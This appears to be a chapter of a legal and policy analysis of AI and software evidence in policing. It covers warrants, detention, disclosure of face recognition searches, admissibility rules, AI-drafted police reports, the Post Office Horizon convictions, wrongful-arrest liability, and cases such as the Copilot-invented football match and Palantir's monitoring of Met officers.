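By law, police usually need a warrant from a judge or magistrate for a search, so a third person already decides whether it goes ahead. This is sensible because a search intrudes on everyone in the home, but delay may let someone destroy evidence. The log reader's doubt shouldn't block the application, but the detective should report it. In England, she has to disclose anything that might undermine her case for the warrant. In the United States, under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a defendant can challenge a warrant if an officer deliberately or recklessly misled the judge about something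 essential.

The third person has to review the application carefully, however. Miguel de Figueiredo, Brett Hashimoto and Dane Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, studied electronic warrant applications in Utah. Judges approved over 98% of them, and the median review took three minutes. Good applications might explain the approval rate, but three minutes is too short to assess a disagreement about 300,000 log entries. The application should therefore identify the few entries on which the detective and the software differ.

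A detective should at least delay an arrest when the software's findings point away from the suspect. If the controller is neither dangerous nor likely to flee, the detective loses little by spending a day finding out why the software cleared her, and a wrongful arrest can't be undone. The rule needs an exception for emergencies, because an officer facing a man with a knife can't wait for a program. Requiring the software's findings to support every arrest would go too far, because it would prevent the arrest of any suspect the software can't assess, including those careful enough to leave no digital record.

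In the original case, the software identifies the controller as the culprit, and the detective believes she is innocent. No arrest follows under the first three rules. Under the fourth, a supervisor might accept the software's conclusion, but after *O'Hara* he couldn't simply order the detective to make the arrest. He would have to give the detective information that made her suspect the controller, or find an officer who already suspected the controller.

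If the human and AI investigators must both agree before police release someone, an innocent person stays in custody whenever either of them accuses her. With the invented rates and independent errors, that happens to 14.5% of innocent people. If both must instead agree before police continue to hold someone, only 0.5% of innocent people stay in custody, but 44% of the guilty go free for the time being, compared with 6% under the first rule.

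The law again gives decisions about detention to someone outside the investigation. In England and Wales, a custody officer has to release a suspect once the grounds for detention end, and police need a magistrates' court's approval to hold anyone without charge beyond 36 hours. In the United States, a judge normally has to confirm probable cause within 48 hours of an arrest without a warrant. If the software's output raises new doubt about a suspect, the custody officer should look at the case again immediately rather than at the next scheduled review.

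The decision is harder when a suspect may kill someone after his release. The police should then carefully consider a warning from either the detective or the software before they let him go. They can also reduce the harm from a mistake by releasing him on strict conditions, such as staying away from the victim. The credit controller threatens nobody, and the police already have her emails, so if either the detective or the log reader doubts that she is guilty, the police should let her go home while they investigate further.

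## Challenging machine evidence in court

Suppose the police charge the credit controller with theft after all. The case against her began when the log reader ranked her as the likely instigator. Her lawyer can't ask the program why it chose her, so he has to examine how it works and how the police used it.

| What the defence needs to know | In the controller's case | How it might help her |
|---|---|---|
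| Whether police used a machine | The log reader named her before the detective had read the messages | The suspicion began with software |
| Which version | The model and prompt on the day of the analysis | An expert can test the same system, not a later one |
| Its settings | How strictly it flagged entries, and which entries it skipped | A looser setting might have found messages that clear her |
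| Its tested error rate | Its results on a hand-labelled sample of these logs | The jury learns how much a flag is worth |
| The alternatives it ranked | Who came second, and how close they were | There may be another suspect |
| What the human reviewer did | The detective read the same entries and thought her innocent | The detective becomes a useful witness for the defence |

The defence lawyer should get these facts through disclosure before trial. If the judge then lets the jury hear the evidence, the lawyer can challenge it in cross-examination. But prosecutors often treat a machine's output as a lead and offer the jury something else, such as a witness who picked the suspect from a line-up. The judge then never has to assess the machine, and a defendant who doesn't get the facts through disclosure may never get them.

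### What prosecutors must disclose about a face search

In the United States, *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the defendant if it is material to guilt or punishment. This includes evidence that would undermine a prosecution witness. The rule is hard to apply to software that nobody has examined, because nobody knows whether its details would favour the defendant.

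Francisco Arteaga's case raised this problem. In November 2019 a man with a gun stole $8,950 from a shop in West New York, New Jersey. A state intelligence centre ran a face search on a still from security footage, found no match and offered to try again with a better image. Detectives instead sent the footage to the New York police, whose search returned Arteaga as a "possible match". Two shop employees then picked him from photo arrays. One of them hadn't seen the robbery but thought she recognised the robber from earlier visits.

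Arteaga's lawyer asked for 13 items, including the software's name and version, source code, error rates, the edited images, the list of candidates and the analyst's qualifications. The prosecution supplied the matched photograph and the top candidates with their scores. The trial judge refused to make it hand over the rest. She reasoned that the software had only provided another photograph for the array, and that the witnesses' identifications had justified the arrest.

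The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, reversed the trial judge in *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023). The judges pointed out that if the match was wrong, the witnesses were looking at an array that didn't contain the robber. The other candidates might include him, and a careless search would cast doubt on the rest of the investigation. The judges also treated the New York police as part of the prosecution team, so prosecutors had to obtain the material themselves and couldn't tell Arteaga to subpoena it. However, they let the identifications stand.

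Winning did Arteaga little good. New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) reports that prosecutors said they couldn't provide the details, largely because the match had been made in another state. By then he had spent nearly four years in jail, and he pleaded guilty so he could go home to his children. A lawyer at the state public defender's office said other defendants were getting the same answer. A right to disclosure won't much help people in jail unless judges penalise prosecutors who don't comply, for example by excluding the identification.

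In June 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court narrowed the rule in *State v. Tybear Miles*. Police investigating a fatal shooting had run a face search on a photograph from an Instagram account that an informant gave them. One search ranked Miles eighth out of ten candidates. Another ranked five different pictures of him first through fifth, above five other people. The state police had no record of any request, and the public defender's office said it was very unclear where the results had come from.

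The justices unanimously rejected a fixed list of 13 items. Prosecutors have to identify the tool and disclose its maker, version, database, operator and published error rates. They have to show how the police used it, including the original image, any edits and the other candidates. The justices ordered this even though the prosecution didn't plan to mention the search at trial, and said this basic information will usually be the minimum for a fair trial. To get source code or other trade secrets, a defendant has to show a specific need. Miles's lawyer admitted he didn't know whether the source code would help.

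This seems a sensible division, since most of the facts in the table aren't trade secrets. But published error rates usually come from tests on clearer pictures than the police had, and the ruling doesn't require anyone to test the software on pictures like theirs. The justices also left the penalty for not complying to the trial judge, so another defendant could end up in Arteaga's position.

### Trade secrets and the answers to them

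Vendors fear that disclosure will give their methods to competitors, and some make police sign non-disclosure agreements. In Miles's case, the state's association of police chiefs, NJSACOP (2025), objected to revealing source code for a tool that it said had played "only a minimal role".

New Jersey uses a two-step test from *State v. Pickett* (2021), a case about the DNA analysis program TrueAllele. The side that wants to keep information secret first has to show good cause. The defendant then has to show a particular need for it. The judge considers what the defence's expert says, how specific the request is, whether a court order could protect the vendor, and any other relevant factors. The second step can be circular, because an expert may not be able to say what is wrong with a program until she has seen it. The basic details that Miles won could give her something specific to ask about.

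A court can use a protective order to limit who sees the code, ban copying and punish leaks. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, Rebecca Wexler (2018) argues that such orders protect vendors enough and that criminal courts shouldn't recognise a special privilege for trade secrets. A case involving a DNA program developed by New York City's crime laboratory supports her argument. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the laboratory to give the defence the source code under a protective order, and the defence's expert found that the program sometimes dropped data from its calculations without making this obvious to users.

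Reading code has limits, however. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code, and its developer estimated that a reviewer reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years. A trained AI model's code may explain very little of its behaviour, which depends mostly on its weights.

Letting the defence's expert run the system may therefore be more useful, and the vendor can keep its code secret. In Miles's case, an expert could crop the Instagram picture in different ways and see how much his rank changed. In the furniture case, she could swap the credit controller's name and job title with a colleague's and run the log reader repeatedly. If it then ranked the colleague highest, the ranking would depend on who people were rather than what they wrote. Black-box tests like these rarely reveal why a system behaves as it does, and they must be run on the version the police used.

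### How judges decide what a jury may hear

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court made federal judges responsible for checking that expert evidence is reliable. They consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other specialists have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and how widely the field accepts it. Sardianos and colleagues point out that the error rate is only one factor, so even a very low rate doesn't guarantee admission.

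Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the side offering an expert has to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, is based on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. Most states have similar rules, but some still use the older *Frye* test, which requires the method to be generally accepted in its field.

The last requirement would probably be the hardest for the log reader to meet. Results on a hand-labelled sample of the wholesaler's own logs might meet it, but a good benchmark score wouldn't.

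Rule 702 was written for expert witnesses. An officer who types in a query and prints the answer isn't one, so the rule may not cover the printout. A federal committee of judges and lawyers therefore proposed Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would cover a witness who said the same thing. The version in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* exempts basic scientific instruments. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

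Commenters disagreed about whether the rule was needed. According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the American Bar Association called it redundant because existing rules cover sophisticated computer analysis. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association replied that courts already receive AI evidence without an expert, especially in criminal cases. Commenters also disliked the wording. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026), which litigates for free-market causes, complained that "machine-generated" could cover any computer printout.

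Some critics feared that the rule would encourage lawyers to leave out the expert. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes the reply of Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, that "the status quo already allows this". She is right that a rule adding requirements is unlikely to make such evidence easier to admit, although judges might come to treat the rule as an approved shortcut.

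The committee redrafted the rule in May 2026. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence, not machines in general, according to the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). An expert would have to explain how the system reliably produced its result, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The side offering the evidence would also have to give the other side reasonable notice. But the committee didn't recommend adopting the rule. It chose to study it further and planned a small conference for the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

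The redraft is a clear improvement, especially the requirement for notice. It wouldn't have helped Arteaga or Miles, though, because the prosecution didn't plan to show the jury a face match in either case.

### A ruling on an AI-enhanced video

The defence can lose these arguments too. Joshua Puloka was accused of killing three people outside a bar near Seattle in 2021 and said he had acted in self-defence. His lawyers wanted to show the jury a bystander's phone video that their expert had sharpened with AI software. The prosecution's expert said the software had produced a version with about 16 times as many pixels as the original, using a method that no forensic video expert had reviewed.

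In March 2024 Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced video under the *Frye* test, which Washington State uses. He found that forensic video analysts didn't accept the technique, and that the video could confuse the jury and lead to a trial within the trial about how the software worked. His decision seems right, because the extra pixels were only estimates of what the camera would have recorded, and in a self-defence case an estimate of where someone's hand was could decide the verdict.

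Puloka's lawyers openly said they had used AI. Fake recordings are harder to deal with because the person offering one says it is real. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) expected to wait and see because existing rules might be flexible enough, and in May 2026 it postponed the question to its next meeting.

### Whether a defendant can confront a machine

The Sixth Amendment gives defendants the right to confront "the witnesses against" them. Since *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), prosecutors generally can't use a testimonial statement (roughly, one made to help prove a case) from someone who doesn't testify at trial, unless that person is unavailable and the defendant has already had a chance to cross-examine them. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court applied this rule to laboratory analysts' certificates.

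Courts have mostly refused to apply the right to confront witnesses to machine-generated data. In *United States v. Washington* (2007), a federal appeals court held that data from instruments that tested a driver's blood were not any person's statements. The defendant could cross-examine the expert who interpreted the data, but had no right to confront the technicians who ran the instruments.

Roth disagrees with this approach in *Machine Testimony* (2017). She argues that when a program reports that a DNA sample matches a defendant, the jury has to trust the program much as it would trust a person. The program may be wrong because of its design, its inputs or a fault, or someone may have built it to mislead, as Volkswagen did with its software for cheating emissions tests. Existing law treats such output like an ordinary object, which is not subject to cross-examination.

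Cross-examination is one way to test a person's credibility, and she suggests equivalents for machines that don't involve putting a computer in the witness box. The defence could get access to the software before trial, see what it had previously reported on the same question, and sometimes question the people who designed it.

One objection is that the Constitution refers to "witnesses", and a program can't take an oath or be unsettled by cross-examination. Another is that *Brady* and *Daubert* could provide everything on Roth's list without stretching the meaning of "witness". They could, but judges have a lot of discretion in applying them, so a constitutional right would be harder to refuse. That right still wouldn't cover a machine that only supplied a lead, unless the courts extended it to evidence that the prosecution never uses at trial.

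The defence can at least question the people who worked alongside the machine. The detective in the furniture case would have to say under oath that she had read the same messages and reached the opposite conclusion. An analyst in a face recognition case can be asked why he chose the ninth candidate instead of the first. The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) that a substitute expert can't simply pass on an absent analyst's findings as the basis for his own opinion, which gives prosecutors a reason to call the person who did the work.

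In the EU, national law mostly governs admissibility. The European Convention on Human Rights sets a minimum standard there and in the UK. In *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), Turkish courts had convicted a teacher largely because data showed that he had used a particular messaging app. The European Court of Human Rights found the trial unfair, partly because he never received the raw data and the courts didn't respond to his request for an independent examination.

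### The computer presumption in England and Wales

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains how this came about. From 1984, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section, and the presumption replaced it in 2000. If a defendant shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution has to prove that it didn't.

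A defendant usually needs the software's records to show this, and the Post Office prosecutions are the worst example of what happens without them. The Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon in 1999 and prosecuted its branch managers when Horizon reported that money was missing. It could prosecute without the police or the Crown Prosecution Service. According to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, the Post Office had also supported the change in the law, and it knew that Horizon had bugs that branch managers couldn't see but didn't tell the defendants.

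Seema Misra ran a Post Office branch in Surrey and blamed its accounting software, Horizon, for a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers asked repeatedly for more data. A jury convicted her of theft in 2010, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021, along with 38 others, because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon.

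The Post Office won more than 700 such convictions between 2000 and 2015. In 2024 Parliament took the unusual step of overturning convictions by statute, around 900 of them according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals*. The 900 include cases brought by other prosecutors. The statute doesn't cover convictions based on older software, and in May 2026 the Post Office was contesting three appeals against such convictions.

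The barrister Paul Marshall, quoted in Solicitors Journal, blames the presumption on the false beliefs that most computer errors are visible to the operator and that most result from what the operator typed. These beliefs would be even less true of an AI system, which can give a fluent wrong answer without any sign of a fault. A language model that invents a football match is also working as built, so it is unclear what it would mean to presume that it "works correctly".

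In January 2025 the government asked for evidence on changing the law. It suggested that reform should cover material that software generates, including AI output, but not material that a device merely records, such as text messages, photographs, breathalyser readings and reports of a phone's contents. This would clearly cover the log reader's ranking but might not cover the wholesaler's logs, although Dai and colleagues found that an agent's software can leave commands out of a log that looks complete.

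The UK government worries, according to a press release, that cases could slow down if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked. Marshall and eight colleagues had proposed a less burdensome solution in *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (2021). The side relying on a system would first disclose its known faults and audit reports, and would have to prove more only if those gave reason for doubt. This would have exposed Horizon's bugs without requiring a certificate for every text message. Probable Futures, a research project led from Northumbria University, warned that any reform also needs money and training for judges. The call for evidence closed in April 2025, and no change to the presumption is publicly known.

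The government wants police to use AI for disclosure. Police currently have to write a summary of every file that could be relevant. In July 2026 the Home Office accepted a recommendation to legislate so that officers can use AI to review evidence (*AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*). Some automation is hard to avoid, but defence lawyers rely on those summaries to decide what to ask for. If the software misses an email that clears a defendant, the defence may never learn that it exists. Police should therefore tell the defence what share of the relevant documents in a hand-checked sample the software found.

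### Police reports drafted by AI

A police report can be the most influential document in a minor case, because many defendants plead guilty before anyone tests the evidence. In 2024 Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, began selling an AI tool called Draft One that drafts these reports. The software transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative with bracketed gaps for the officer to fill. At launch, the software did not use the video. The officer edits the draft, confirms that it is accurate and copies it into the police force's system.

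AI-drafted police reports can treat background noise as part of the incident. In Heber City, Utah, one stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing nearby. That error was obvious, but an officer could easily miss one that changed "I didn't hit him" to "I did hit him". In 2024 prosecutors in King County, Washington, told police not to send them AI-drafted reports, and mentioned one that referred to an officer who hadn't been at the scene.

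There is little published evidence about such errors. The trial by Adams and colleagues measured time, not accuracy. Axon says that in a blind comparison, Draft One's reports were at least as good as officers' own on completeness, neutrality, objectivity, terminology and coherence. But Axon ran the study, and a report can be neutral and coherent but still wrong. A better test would check drafts against the recordings, and would also insert known errors into drafts and count how many remain in the reports officers sign.

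A lawyer can't do this for an individual report if the first draft is gone. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Draft One didn't keep the first draft. It quoted an Axon product manager who said that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches". If the final report says that a suspect "lunged" at the officer, nobody can tell without the draft whether the officer chose the word or accepted the model's. If the word proves wrong, she can blame the software, and the lawyer can't check whether that's true.

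Axon can reply that the recording still exists and that officers have always thrown away rough drafts. The recording is the better evidence of what people said, but it may not show what happened off camera, where the officer's own account matters most. And an AI draft, unlike a rough draft she wrote herself, shows what the officer was given and what she changed.

California's SB 524 does the most to solve this. Besides the disclosure and signature, it requires the police to name the AI program, keep the first draft for as long as the final report, and record who ran the program and which footage it used. The draft doesn't count as the officer's statement, so a lawyer probably can't accuse her of contradicting herself, but he can ask why she left a particular sentence in. Utah's 2025 law requires a notice that the police used AI and a certificate that the author checked the report for accuracy.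 It doesn't require anyone to keep the draft, so a defendant can find out that AI helped write the report but not what it wrote.

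## Who answers for a wrong result

A defendant who shows in court that the software was wrong may be acquitted, but the verdict doesn't compensate her or settle who was at fault. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams over a mistaken facial recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the case before trial, and he then had to work out whom to sue.

| Party | United States | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
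| Officer | The claimant must show an arrest without probable cause; qualified immunity applies unless the officer broke clearly established law | The police must justify the arrest; reasonable grounds for suspicion and a need to arrest defeat the claim |
| Supervisor | The claimant must show the supervisor's own misconduct; qualified immunity applies here too | Claims are rare; poor supervision can lead to misconduct proceedings |
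| Police force | The claimant must show that a city policy, custom or failure to train caused the violation; cities have no qualified immunity | The chief officer is liable for officers' wrongful acts on duty, whatever the force's policy |
| Vendor | The claimant must show that a defect or carelessness caused the arrest; disclaimers and the police's own decision protect the vendor | Much the same |
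| Body that approved the purchase | The claimant must show that its decision caused the violation; members are immune for legislative votes | A court can quash an unlawful decision but seldom awards damages for it |

### The officer and the supervisor

Williams sued the city, its police chief and the detective under section 1983, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. That federal statute lets people sue officials who violate their constitutional rights.

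A detective who obtained a warrant starts with a good defence, because a judge approved the arrest. Under *Malley v. Briggs* (1986), the claimant has to show that no reasonably competent officer would have thought the evidence sufficient. Alternatively, the claimant can show that the officer misled the judge. Williams alleged that the detective did this by leaving important facts out of the warrant application, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. New technology adds to the officer's protection, since there may be no earlier ruling on similar facts to make the law "clearly established".

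Porcha Woodruff's case shows how hard these claims are to win. Detroit police arrested her for carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, after a facial recognition search produced her photograph and the victim picked her from a line-up. In August 2025, Judge Judith Levy of the U.S. District Court ruled for the detective without a trial (*Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2025). Michigan Public (2025) reports that the judge found the detective wasn't immediately aware of evidence that would have ruled Woodruff out as an accomplice. Woodruff's lawyer said that investigators should have looked further and that he would appeal.

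The ruling depends on what the detective knew, which is the weak point in the American rule. Once police have probable cause, they generally have no duty to keep looking for evidence of innocence, so an officer who checks less is less likely to find evidence he could be held liable for ignoring. Officers are more likely to be held liable when the signs of a mistake are obvious. In 2025 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan and three other states, denied immunity to police who had handcuffed an 11-year-old Black girl while looking for a white woman. It also denied immunity to a Detroit detective accused of withholding evidence and using a suggestive identification from a single photograph, according to *Sixth Circuit Denies Qualified Immunity For Cop Framing Innocent Man* (2025). By that standard, Angela Lipps's tattoos may matter more to her claim than the software's error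 rate.

In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the Supreme Court held that each official is liable only for their own misconduct. A supervisor therefore isn't liable just for being in charge, and the claimant needs evidence that the supervisor approved the arrest or knowingly let it happen.

Police officers who lose civil rights cases rarely pay with their own money. Joanna Schwartz (2014), in *Police Indemnification*, studied dozens of American police departments and found that officers personally paid 0.02% of the money claimants recovered in such cases. Their employers paid nearly all the rest.

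### The police force

Although the city usually pays, it isn't automatically liable for what its officers do. Since *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), claimants have had to show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. Williams argued that Detroit had no face recognition policy when its officers searched for him and hadn't trained them in the risks. A failure to train officers makes the city liable only if it was deliberately indifferent to the danger, and courts normally expect a pattern of similar violations as proof. The first person wrongly arrested because of a new tool therefore has a weaker claim against the city than later victims, who can cite the first arrest as evidence.

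Michael Oliver, another Detroit man whom police arrested after a wrong match, faced all of these defences in his lawsuit. The city and the detective argued in a motion that the warrant was valid on its face, that nobody had knowingly lied to the judge, that the detective had qualified immunity and that Oliver hadn't proved any policy or custom. They withdrew the motion in March 2024 and settled, and the case ended in August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*.

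English law is more favourable to the claimant at this stage. He sues the chief officer, who is liable for constables' wrongful acts on duty, and the police have to prove that the arrest was lawful. If they do, he gets nothing for false imprisonment, even if he was innocent. A data protection claim might still succeed if the force used inaccurate data without taking reasonable care, and compensation can cover distress. EU law also gives people a right to compensation when police process their data unlawfully.

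He can also complain. The force investigates most complaints itself, and the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) handles the most serious. A finding of gross misconduct can end an officer's career, but the complainant needs a separate claim to get compensation.

### The vendor and the buyer

The person arrested has no contract with the vendor, and the police force's own contract may give the force little to enforce. *The Perpetual Line-Up* (Clare Garvie, Alvaro Bedoya and Jonathan Frankle, 2016), a study of face recognition by American police, reports that the company FaceFirst advertised 95% accuracy but disclaimed, in its contract with a San Diego agency, any warranty that the product was accurate or reliable.

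Vendors also warn that a match is only a lead. If a detective ignores that warning, the vendor can say the detective's decision caused the arrest. The ACLU of Maryland says police had received such a warning in most of the known wrongful arrests. So far, these warnings have done more to protect vendors than suspects. Of the six American lawsuits the ACLU of Maryland lists, only one names a private company, the eyewear group EssilorLuxottica, which owned a shop and did not sell the software.

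Product liability law doesn't fill the gap. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market from 9 December 2026, but it compensates only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data, not for detention itself.

A police force has more power to bargain with a vendor before it signs a contract than an arrested person has afterwards. It could require the vendor to pay if error rates are higher in use than in testing, and to keep old versions of the system for defence experts. The body that approves the purchase could insist on these terms. In London that is the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (Mopac), which in May 2026 blocked a £50 million contract for Palantir to automate intelligence analysis in criminal investigations. Jewish News' *Sadiq Khan's emails to be searched in Palantir legal battle* reports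 that Mopac blocked the contract because the Metropolitan Police had seriously considered only one supplier and hadn't submitted its procurement strategy for approval.

Palantir sued, alleging that Mopac had really objected to its values and ethics. The two sides later settled and said in a joint statement that values and ethics had played no part, according to UA.News' *Palantir and London mayor's office settle police contract lawsuit*. Mopac, the approving body, stopped the purchase because of how the police had bought the software, and its published reasons didn't concern how often the software was wrong.

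### What Williams's claim changed

Detroit paid Williams $300,000, White reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (2024). The city admitted no liability. More unusually, the settlement includes rules that a federal court can enforce until June 2028, set out in the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024).

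The rules address the specific mistakes in his case. Besides barring arrests based only on a match and a line-up, they require independent, reliable evidence before police can put someone in a line-up because of a face match. The line-up can't include the photograph that the search found. An officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect shows witnesses one picture at a time, and the witnesses say how confident they are. Two supervisors have to approve a warrant request, according to the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024). A later claimant could name the supervisors and ask what they had read before they signed.

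Each match also comes with a report that must accompany any warrant application naming the person matched. The report must list the flaws in the image and how many other photographs of the same person were in the database. If the database holds six pictures of a man and the software returned only one, a judge has reason to doubt the match. The report must also include a warning that any match is false if the culprit isn't in the database. Breaking the face recognition policy is major misconduct, and the penalty is dismissal.

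BridgeDetroit reports that Detroit police ran nine face searches in 2025, down from 28 in 2024 and about 100 in 2023. The department attributes the fall to the new rules. This is good evidence that the settlement changed what officers do, since a 2019 policy had already barred arrests based only on a match and hadn't prevented Woodruff's.

It is less clear whether the change made arrests more accurate. Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead, compared with 60% of the 115 requests in 2020, and the department has no figures on how many leads ended in arrest or conviction. The settlement also required the department to review every arrest and warrant that had followed a face recognition lead since 2017, and to tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence. The department says it has finished this audit, but it couldn't immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary of the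 findings. The public doesn't know how many other people, if any, were in Williams's position.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human, who had only limited control over it, while the people who designed or bought it escape blame. The title compares that human to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, except that the human protects the system.

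One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts blamed the operators for misreading the situation, although the designers had given them a misleading instrument. The charge that Arizona prosecutors brought against the safety driver after the Uber crash fits the same pattern.

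The idea involves two claims that need separate evidence: that the person had little control, and that the person took more than a fair share of the blame. The second claim often doesn't hold in American wrongful arrests. The detective in Woodruff's case won, and Detroit paid Williams. In such cases, the arrested person usually bears the harm.

### The football match that never happened

On 6 November 2025 Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without visiting supporters. The city's Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises on events, had recommended the ban after a briefing from West Midlands Police. The force later gave the group a written report citing a November 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. In a 2026 letter, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, the chief inspector of constabulary, Andy Cooke, says that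 an interviewee traced the false reference to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had told Cooke and a committee of MPs that the force hadn't used AI for the report. He later apologised for unintentionally misleading the MPs, according to The New Arab's *Ex-police chief referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*.

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies, including the invented match, and didn't attribute the other seven to AI. The force's report said, for example, that Maccabi fans in Amsterdam had thrown innocent people into a river, but Dutch police told him someone had thrown one Maccabi fan into a canal. He concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessment, and that nobody had properly validated some of the material because it hadn't gone through the force's intelligence unit.

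Copilot's error also can't have persuaded the panel to recommend the ban on 16 October, because the match appeared in the report of 24 October, which was written for a meeting to consider the question afresh. Cooke thought the report's inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds earlier, but he didn't establish what difference Copilot's error made.

*IOPC will not rule out conduct investigations* (Jacques, 2026) reported that Guildford retired in January 2026 and that the local police and crime commissioner referred him to the IOPC. The watchdog had already decided to investigate on its own initiative. On 26 August the IOPC (2026) announced that it was investigating Guildford, another senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two more senior officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did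 nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The IOPC said that the notices given to the five don't necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings, and it has announced no findings since.

The moral crumple zone fits this case badly, because the staff member couldn't control what Copilot produced but could have looked up the fixture in a minute. The chief constable and three other senior officers were also blamed. Elish's account does fit in one respect, since the person who ran the searches faces a more serious allegation than two of the senior officers who planned the operation. If the force had approved Copilot for intelligence work without teaching staff to check its output, that would be a reason for leniency.

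People can also use the software as an excuse, a danger that Elish's idea doesn't cover. "AI hallucination" became the best-known finding about a report that was mostly wrong for other reasons. If a force responded only by restricting Copilot, those other causes would remain.

### The Derbyshire allegation

In June 2026 Derbyshire Constabulary said it had opened a criminal investigation into an officer who allegedly used AI "to create evidential material in a number of cases". The suspected offence is perverting the course of justice. The force removed the officer from frontline duties and had made no arrests, according to Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026). Henrys reported in *Police officer being investigated 'for using AI to create evidential material'* that the Crown Prosecution Service was contacting defence teams and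 courts whose cases the officer's conduct may have affected. On 12 November TechRadar's *AI misuse in policing is a warning for any organization* still described the misuse as alleged and under investigation.

The force hasn't said what the material was, so we can't tell whether the officer could be a moral crumple zone. Perverting the course of justice requires intent. If he asked a chatbot to invent a witness's account, he controlled the tool completely and the blame would be his. If he used AI to tidy up true statements and missed a sentence it had added, he would look much more like Elish's operators, especially if colleagues did the same and no supervisor objected.

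The second possibility is plausible. Wilkins reports in *Cop Accused of Using AI to Fake Evidence* that, days before the allegation became public, the head of PoliceAI, Alex Murray, said the centre had told some forces to stop using generative AI to prepare court statements because they hadn't completed the necessary checks. So other officers had been doing something similar, either with their forces' knowledge or through their forces' neglect. Wilkins thinks mere laziness is unlikely because the investigation is so serious, but this is a guess.

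### When software investigates the police

London's Metropolitan Police has also used a machine investigator on its own staff. In a pilot with Palantir, the force combined data it already held on them, such as shift records, absences and use of its computer systems, to look for signs of misconduct. In April 2026 it published the results of a week's work with the tool and the force's other new capabilities.

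| Suspected conduct | Result |
|---|---|
| Serious corruption and crime | Two officers arrested; two others suspended |
| Abuse of the shift-rostering system for gain | 98 officers under assessment for misconduct; about 500 warned with prevention notices |
| Too little time in the office | 42 senior leaders under assessment |
| Undeclared membership of the Freemasons | 12 officers under investigation for gross misconduct; 30 prevention notices |

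Arrests had risen to three by 28 April, according to The Independent's *Police federation consider legal action against Met over use of Palantir AI* (2026). Reports that the tool "flagged hundreds" of officers are probably right, but the force didn't give a total for flags, say how many it had dismissed as wrong, or separate the cases the software found from those the force already suspected. A large number of people under assessment shows that the tool creates work for investigators, but its accuracy will depend on how many of the allegations they prove.

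In its *MPF Statement on Use of AI to monitor Police Officers*, the Metropolitan Police Federation, which represents more than 30,000 officers, complained that nobody had told it an upgrade of monitoring software would include Palantir's AI. The federation objected to "automated suspicion" and to round-the-clock location tracking that could follow officers home. It feared that managers would use the data to question overtime or sickness without finding out the context. It advised members to be extremely cautious about carrying work devices off duty, and was considering legal action under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

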